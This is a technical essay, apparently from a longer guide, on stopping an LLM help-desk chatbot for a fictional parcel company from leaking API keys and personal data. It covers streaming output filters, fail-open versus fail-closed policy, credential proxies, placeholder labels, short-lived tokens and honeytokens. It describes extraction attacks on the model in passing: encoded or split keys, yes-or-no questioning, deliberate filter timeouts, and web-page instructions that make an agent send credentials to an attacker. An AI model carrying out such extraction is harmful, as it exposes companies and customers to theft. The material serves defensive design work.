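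The other condition is spare capacity. The processor was never more than 65% busy in these tests, so requests seldom had to wait long. Each exchange needs two calls, one for the message and one for the reply, so if about 1% of calls take longer than 100 ms, about 2% of exchanges include a slow call.

### Checking a reply while the model is still writing it

Most chatbots stream their replies, showing words as the model generates them, so a customer can start reading after a fraction of a second. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that if a filter is designed for complete texts, the application must either hold back the whole reply until the check is done or show words that the filter has not yet approved.

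*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a small language model filters the chatbot's output for harmful content. The application collects tokens into chunks that end at punctuation marks and shows each chunk only after the filter has approved it. The filter reads each chunk together with everything before it while the chatbot's model writes the next one.

They give formulas for the total time. Let *N* be the number of tokens in the reply, *M* the number of chunks, *D* the time for one check and *v* the model's speed in tokens per second. If the filter checks once at the end, or if the model stops and waits after every chunk, the totals are

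$$T_{\text{end}} = \frac{N}{v} + D, \qquad T_{\text{wait}} = \frac{N}{v} + MD.$$

If the model keeps writing during each check, only the part of the check that outlasts the next chunk causes a delay, plus one full check after the last chunk:

$$T_{\text{alongside}} = \frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N}{Mv}\right) + D.$$

In their data, an average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 ms. Tern writes 50 tokens a second, so a ten-token chunk takes 200 ms. A 36 ms check therefore always finishes before the next chunk is ready, and the middle term is zero.

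| When the filter checks | First words appear | Reply is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| After each chunk, while the model waits | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| After each chunk, while the model writes | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

Checking chunks while the model writes takes no longer in total than one check at the end, and the customer starts reading three seconds sooner. The checks add further delay only when the model writes a chunk in less than 36 ms, which happens above about 280 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the formula gives an added delay of about 107 ms (the paper prints 102.5 ms), much less than the 576 ms that stopping to wait for each of the sixteen checks would add.

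Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying stored replies, using average values for every chunk and leaving out network time. Real chunks vary, and one that ends at an early comma may contain only two tokens, which take 40 ms to write. Tern's speed still leaves plenty of spare time. Even a check that took 104 ms, the worst P99 in Uber's tests, would finish in the time it takes to write an average chunk.

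Reading the reply sixteen times instead of once takes more computation and gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. One wrong verdict is enough to stop a harmless reply. SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless replies at some point, averaged over five test sets. Repeating an exact search for a long key doesn't add false alarms, because it doesn't make a harmless sentence any more likely to contain the key.

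### Secrets that fall across two chunks

Streaming can divide a secret even when nobody is trying to steal it. Ten tokens of English are about 40 characters. If the application cuts the reply every 40 characters, a cut falls inside Tern's 29-character key 70% of the time, since 28 of the 40 possible positions split it. The filter then gets the key in two pieces, as in the earlier example of the divided key, and finds no match in either, even though the model printed the whole key in one reply.

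Cutting at punctuation helps with Tern's key, which contains none, but not with secrets that contain commas or full stops. SentGuard's rule cuts at every comma and full stop, with no exception for web addresses or code. It would split a JSON Web Token into three chunks at its dots, and a pattern that expects all three parts would match none of them. It would also split a telephone number written as 212.555.0147 into three.

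The usual fix is to overlap the chunks, as LiteLLM does for very long texts. For Tern's key, the filter searches the last 28 characters of the checked text together with the next chunk.

An overlap ensures that the filter finds the key, but possibly too late. If the application has already shown those 28 characters, the customer may have all of the key except its last character, which is easy to guess. The application must therefore hold back the last 28 characters until the next chunk has passed the filter. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes about 200 characters of ordinary English a second, so this adds a delay of about 0.14 seconds.

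The application can hold back even less text if the rule matches pieces of the key. If the filter blocks any eight consecutive random characters of the key, the application only has to hold back seven. When the eighth arrives, the filter stops the reply, and the customer has seen only the key's prefix, "tern_".

Longer secrets would make a fixed delay annoying. GitHub's new tokens, at about 520 characters, would require a delay of more than two and a half seconds. The application can instead hold back only text that might be the start of a secret, such as an unbroken run that begins with "ghs_", and release everything else immediately. For encoded text, the filter can likewise wait for a long run of Base64 characters to end before decoding it. For names, the filter needs a complete sentence so that spaCy can use the surrounding words, and the model takes about half a second to write a sentence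 of 20 words. Tern would probably do best to stream whole sentences, with an overlap between them.

The application can delete text from the page after displaying it, but the customer's browser has already received it. Tern can replace a key after half of it has appeared, but it can't replace Mr Wieland's home telephone number.

Results for harmful content don't carry over directly to secrets. Kavumba and colleagues trained a filter to predict from the beginning of a reply whether the rest is likely to be harmful. In a test on 813 harmful replies, their largest model intervened on time in 92.6% of cases, meaning by the end of the first sentence that the test's creators had marked as harmful. It intervened late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. For a secret, the end of the sentence may be too late, because the sentence may contain the whole key. Prediction could still be a useful addition, since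 words such as "The tracking key is" give a warning before the key's first character appears, but Kavumba and colleagues did not test it on stored secrets.

### When the answer does not come

The application needs a time limit for the filter, which can differ from the latency budget. Suppose Tern aims for 100 ms and also gives up at 100 ms. With a P99 close to 100 ms, about 1% of checks, or 100 of Tern's 10,000 replies a day, would miss the limit. If Tern waits up to one second instead, nearly all of these customers get their reply after a delay they will hardly notice.

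A longer limit also leaves room for one retry. But when a filter is slow from overload, retries from every client make it slower. In a test by Pandey and Singh, 100 programs used the same simulated model provider. When the provider had a brief fault, all of them retried at the same fixed interval and together exceeded its rate limit each time, and 25% of the requests failed permanently. Pandey and Singh recommend waiting longer after each failure, adding a random amount to each wait, and using a circuit breaker, which stops all requests to a failing service for a while so that it can recover. A one-second limit is too short for a series of increasing waits, so Tern should retry once, after a short random delay, and send the second request to a different machine.

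If there is still no answer, the application can either send the reply unchecked, which is called failing open, or withhold it, which is called failing closed. Suppose the filter gives no answer for one reply in a thousand, or ten a day. If Tern fails closed, ten customers a day get an apology and have to ask again. If it fails open, ten unchecked replies go out each day, which would cause one leak in about 1,000 days if 1 reply in 10,000 holds a secret, as in the earlier example.

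Failing open can therefore seem reasonable when leaks are accidental. But if a customer can make the filter time out on purpose, for instance with the encoded filler described earlier, they can do it on the reply that contains the secret, and that reply then goes out unchecked.

Failing closed removes that route but lets other people cause an outage. A customer who floods the filter with replies that are slow to check can stop the help desk for everyone, and so can a fault at the company that runs the filter. Pandey and Singh describe another LiteLLM bug in which a counter of active requests did not go back down after certain errors. It eventually reached its limit, and the gateway then refused every new request although none were running. If Tern's filter sat behind such a gateway and failed closed, the chatbot would stop replying until someone reset the counter. Limits on the length of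 replies and on each customer's share of the filter's time make deliberate outages harder but don't prevent faults in the service itself.

For API keys, failing closed is clearly right, because an apology does much less harm than a stolen key. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) gives an example policy for automated safety checks that withholds an action when the checker is too uncertain, as well as when it finds something unsafe, and queues the case for review. Tern could treat a late verdict the same way and have someone look at the withheld replies each day. A sudden increase would be an early sign of a fault or an attack.

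### Crashes counted as successful attacks

The difference between a leak and an outage also affects how people measure defences. Jain and colleagues ran a competition called Security Arena in March and April 2026, in which teams wrote attacking and defending programs around the same language model, gpt-oss-20b. In 838 of the 18,422 contests in the final rounds, the defending program crashed, timed out or returned an error. The organisers first recorded all 838 as wins for the attacker.

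This scoring treats every failure as a leak, which is the worst case for a system that fails open. Jain and colleagues excluded these contests from their analysis, which reduced the attackers' wins from 4,277 of 18,422 (23.2%) to 3,439 of 17,584 (19.6%).

Leaving failures out distorts the results in a different way. The team with the best defence by this measure lost 25 of the 438 contests that counted, or 5.7%, but most teams had about 880 contests that counted. If the team's missing contests had counted as losses, its loss rate would have been about 53%, the worst in the field.

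Neither ranking shows what would happen in use. If Tern ran this defence and failed closed, few attackers would succeed, but about half of all conversations might end in an error. Anyone comparing filters needs to know how many attacks succeeded, how many a working filter stopped, and how many ended without a verdict.

### A budget of 100 ms

Tern can run all the detectors described so far on a 2,000-character reply within 100 ms if the filter is in the same data centre as the application. The allowances below are rough, and Tern would replace them with its own measurements.

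| Step | Replies | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Network, there and back | all | 5 ms |
| Queue | all | 10 ms |
| Clean copy, exact matching and tally | all | 1 ms |
| Decoding and searching again | all | 5 ms |
| Key formats, checksums and entropy | all | 5 ms |
| Presidio with spaCy's large model | all | 35 ms |
| Language model, alongside Presidio | about 5% | 60 ms |

The first five steps take 26 ms. Presidio brings the total for an ordinary reply to 61 ms. If the rules find something doubtful, such as a random-looking string in no known format or a run of yes-or-no questions about a key, the language model starts at the same time as Presidio, and the total is 86 ms. spaCy's transformer model does not fit the time budget on an ordinary processor, and on a graphics processor it would use nearly the whole budget by itself.

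The budget leaves 74 ms for the model, which is close to the P90 that Uber measured. By Uber's figures, between 1% and 10% of calls take longer than that, so with 500 doubtful replies a day, between 5 and 50 customers would wait a little longer than planned.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Uber's speed depends on keeping its own processors running all day, which makes little sense for 500 calls. Tern could send doubtful replies to a hosted model and accept a half-second delay, but it would then be sending possible secrets to another company. Before sending a reply, it should at least replace the suspicious string with a description of its length and characters. If that is too much trouble, Tern can leave out the model and redact doubtful strings.

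Exact matching takes so little time that Tern should also run it inside the application, where it doesn't depend on the network or the queue. The application can then catch the registered key in its plain form even when the separate service is down. If the service misses the one-second limit, Tern should withhold any reply that the decoding and format rules have not finished checking. The application can remove every name in the order record by exact matching, so if only Presidio is late, Tern can send the reply when the model's input contained no free text and withhold it when the input included something like a courier's note.

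## Can the model do its work without holding the secret?

Tern's filter has to guard the tracking key only because the developers put the key in the system prompt. The model needs only the parcel's location, which ordinary code can look up with the key and pass to the model. If the model never receives a secret, it can't print it, encode it or divide it over ten replies, whatever a customer asks.

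OWASP also advises keeping keys out of the model's input. In August, it published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry on leaked system prompts is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and covers everything the model reads but the user doesn't see, including tool descriptions and retrieved text. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* says developers should assume that users can discover this text and should keep credentials out of it. Deep and colleagues, whose output filter performed well, also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts where possible.

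Many developers still don't follow this advice. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools), and notes that the instructions for MCP software often tell developers to put keys there. Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026* (2026) adds that these files were on public GitHub and that 8.8% of the secrets, or about 2,100, worked when GitGuardian found them. GitGuardian sells secret detection, and its count doesn't show what share of agents have this problem. In a sample of 17,022 agent add-ons, Chen and colleagues found credentials written directly into 107, or 0.6%.

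### A tool call without the key

A tool is an operation that the application offers to the model, with a name and a list of inputs. Suppose Tern offers one called track_parcel, which takes a tracking number. When Ines Okafor asks where her parcel is, five things happen:

1. The model writes a request containing the tool's name and her tracking number.
2. Tern's code checks that the parcel belongs to the customer who is logged in.
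3. The code takes the key from a secure store, adds it to the request, and sends the request to the tracking service.
4. The service answers. The code picks out the parcel's status, its depot and the expected delivery date, and discards the rest.
5. The model receives those three values and writes its reply.

This prevents the leak, because a customer who persuades the model to print everything it has read gets only the name of a tool and three facts about their own parcel.

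Agents that write and run their own programs can't always work from a fixed list of tools. For these agents, Anthropic recommends a proxy, a program outside the agent's environment that adds credentials to outgoing requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes such a proxy for healthcare agents. Each agent sends its requests to a neighbouring program that holds all the keys, limits how many requests the agent can make, and forwards them only to approved destinations. An audit of the same agents had found keys scattered through start-up scripts and configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read.

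Some programs expect to find a key on the machine where they run. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a service that gives them a meaningless placeholder and replaces it with the real key in outgoing requests. The safety of this method depends on two settings. The first limits the replacement to requests sent to allowed destinations. Without it, instructions on a hostile web page could lead the agent to send the placeholder to an attacker's server, which would receive the real key. The second limits the replacement to request headers, where most services expect the key. Without it, the agent could save the placeholder in a note on an allowed service and read back the real key.

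Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's Corvic Security Vault, a system of this kind. A program running inside it made an authenticated request to GitHub, although the researchers found no key in the program's settings, in twelve common file locations, or in its own copy of the request. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and no key appeared. All 16 checks passed. One connection to another service failed because the vault put the key in a header and the service required it in the web address, but this exposed nothing.

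This was a small test by the seller, and it did not cover redirects or an approved service that an attacker had taken over. Kenney and colleagues, who acknowledge that the vault leaves some problems unsolved, scored eight threats from 1 to 25 by their own judgement. With the vault, the score for secrets pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for connections with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. An agent can still use a key it can't read. If Tern's code skipped step 2, a customer could ask about a neighbour's parcel and the code would look it up, even though the key stayed hidden.

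### Checking access before the model reads

The check in step 2 must use the customer's login, because a customer can type any name into a chat. It must also run in ordinary code. OWASP advised in its 2025 edition that developers should never let the model decide who may see what.

Tern should check individual fields as well as whole records. Ines Okafor needs the status of her parcel, but not Mr Wieland's home telephone number. If the database query leaves the number out, the model can't reveal it and Presidio doesn't have to find it. The same approach works for the clock repairer's anonymous gift. If the query leaves out the depot, the business account and the trade, the model can't give away the sender through those details.

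Access checks are harder when an application searches documents by meaning. Suppose Tern searches all customers' courier notes, picks the ten closest to a question, and then removes the ones this customer may not read. If seven remain and the customer can find that out, they learn that three notes belonging to other customers match the question. SC Media reports that the 2026 list warns of this kind of inference between customers, even where the login system works. Tern should restrict the search to the customer's own notes before ranking them.

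Access checks prevent leaks of anything the customer's question doesn't require. They can't decide what the model does with the data that remains.

### Labels in place of personal data

Placeholder substitution hides personal data from the model while letting it write about the people concerned. The application swaps each value for a label, records which label stands for which value, and puts the values back into the reply. LiteLLM offers this with Presidio as the detector, so any name that Presidio misses still reaches the model.

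Suppose an order's notes read "Left with Rosalind Achterberg at no. 14. Sender Tomasz Wieland, 212-555-0147." The model receives "Left with <PERSON_1> at no. 14. Sender <PERSON_2>, <PHONE_1>." It can answer Ines Okafor's question without receiving either name, as long as it copies the right label exactly. The table shows what happens when it gets the label wrong.

| The model writes | The customer reads |
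|---|---|
| <PERSON_1> has your parcel. | Rosalind Achterberg has your parcel. |
| <Person 1> has your parcel. | <Person 1> has your parcel. |
| A neighbour has your parcel. | A neighbour has your parcel. |
| <PERSON_2> has your parcel. | Tomasz Wieland has your parcel. |

An altered label looks odd but reveals nothing, and the application can repair most altered labels by ignoring capitals and punctuation when it searches for them. A dropped label makes the answer less useful. A swapped label is the worst of these errors because the reply reads normally but sends the customer to the wrong person and discloses the sender's name. The examples in LiteLLM's manual use labels without numbers, such as [PERSON], so two people in the same text would get the same label. The manual has no figures for how often models alter or drop labels, so Tern would have to count the errors in its own replies.

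Substitution is effective against encoding. If a customer asks for the sender's telephone number backwards, the model can reverse only the label. The reply then contains ">1_ENOHP<", which the application doesn't recognise and doesn't replace. The same happens if the model encodes the label in Base64 or splits it across two replies. The number can reach the customer only in full and in its ordinary form, which exact matching catches easily, provided the filter runs after the application has restored the values.

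The secret can still reach the wrong person. If a customer asks for the sender's number, the model may answer with <PHONE_1>, and the application will insert Mr Wieland's number, even though the model never saw it. LiteLLM's restoring step puts back values that the user typed in, so users normally see only their own data, but Tern's values come from an order record that also describes other people. According to LiteLLM's manual, restoring values does not scan the reply, and scanning it requires a separate setting. Tern should record who may see each value and restore only those that this customer may see.

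A mix-up between sessions would be harder to notice. If every session starts numbering people at <PERSON_1> and the application uses another session's table by mistake, the reply will look normal but contain a stranger's name. Tern can add a random session code to each label, so a label from one session has no match in another session's table.

Substitution therefore prevents a leak to the user only when the application leaves the label in place. If the application restores the value, substitution still keeps the data from the company that runs the model and makes disguises useless, but something else has to check who receives the reply.

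### Making a leaked key less useful

When a model has to handle a credential or the secure store fails, Tern can limit the damage by restricting what each credential can do and how long it works.

Tern's current key opens every parcel record and never expires. The tracking service could instead issue a separate token for each conversation. Ines Okafor's token would work for five minutes and open only her parcel's record. If the model printed it, she could use it to look up her own parcel, which she can already do.

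A short lifetime is particularly effective against slow extraction. Extracting a random 24-character token through yes-or-no answers takes at least 143 replies. At 3.2 seconds each, that is more than seven and a half minutes, so a five-minute token expires before the extraction is finished, after about 93 replies. But a customer who gets the token in two halves needs less than seven seconds, and then only the narrow permissions help.

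Governments recommend both restrictions. NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) is joint guidance from several countries' security agencies, issued in May. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. CyberScoop reports that the agencies also recommend short-lived credentials and a separate, verified identity for each agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to count every key and logged-in session an agent can reach as part of the damage the agent could do.

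### Replacing a key after a suspected leak

Rotation means issuing a new key and cancelling the old one. It limits the damage from a leak that has already happened, and people often neglect it. GitGuardian retested credentials that it had found exposed and working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked a year later. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of breaking the systems that depend on a key.

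Deleting an exposed credential does not remove the need to cancel it. After developers removed credentials from their add-ons, Chen and colleagues found the same credentials in more than 50 independent copies of the code. Those copies become harmless only when the issuer cancels the credentials.

Rotating a key is much easier when one store holds it. Anthropic's vault service, for example, periodically checks for updated credentials during a session, so a new key takes effect without a restart. With such a store, Tern could replace its key whenever the filter finds a piece of it in a reply, even if the alarm might be false. If the key were in the system prompts of several applications, the developers would have to find and change every copy first.

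### Dummy keys that raise an alarm

If anyone tries to use a planted dummy credential, the service that receives it alerts the credential's owner to the leak. GitGuardian offers these dummy credentials as "honeytokens."

If Tern's code adds the real key outside the model, a dummy can be the only key in the prompt. Almost any attempt to use the dummy then means that someone has extracted it, whereas the model could use the decoys described earlier by mistake.

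The alarm works even if the model prints the dummy in an encoding the filter doesn't know, because the thief has to decode the dummy before trying it. Tern can locate a leak by using a different dummy in each place. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues gave each add-on a mock credential with its own marker so that they could trace any disclosure to the add-on and the test run. Tern could also generate a new dummy for every session, so that an alarm would identify the conversation.

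The dummy key sets off an alarm only after it has leaked and the thief tries to use it. It gives no warning if a customer extracts the refund rules or a stranger's address and never tries the key.

### What the model still has to read

Tern can keep its key completely away from the model, but not the order record. Ines Okafor needs to know that Mrs Achterberg has her parcel, so the name must appear in the reply. The same name would be a leak in a reply to most other people. A tool for Tern's staff would be harder still, because an employee may need to discuss several customers' records in one conversation.

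Coding agents have a different problem because they come across keys while working. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a folder of code can expose credentials, and advises developers to leave out files that contain them. Developers' machines hold many other secrets. In GitGuardian's analysis of machines compromised in one large attack, 44% held more than ten. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes tool software that stores keys in unencrypted files at predictable locations. An agent may also read a key in a log, as happened with most of the leaking add-ons that Chen and colleagues identified.

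A tool may also return a secret. Some services accept a long-lived key and send back a temporary token. Anthropic's vault replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so a returned token reaches the agent's environment unaltered. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy with an option that deliberately passes real tokens through. An error message from Tern's tracking service could also contain the request that caused it, including the key. For a fixed tool, selecting only the needed fields, as in step 4, prevents such leaks. For an agent that reads whole files and error messages, the application can run the filter's rules on each tool result before the model receives it. The rules have the same weaknesses there as they do on a reply.

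Several kinds of leak are therefore left for the output filter:

- personal data that the model needed for its answer but includes in a reply to the wrong person, or in more detail than the question requires
- keys that nobody registered, from notes, files, logs and tool results
- values that the application restored from labels for a customer who should not see them
- facts that identify someone only in combination, where the access checks did not remove them
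- registered keys that reached the model because of a mistake

Tern should keep its hidden tracking key on the filter's exact-matching list because of that last kind. If the filter finds the key, a developer has probably pasted it back into a prompt, or a tool has returned it. Tern then needs to replace the key and find out which happened.
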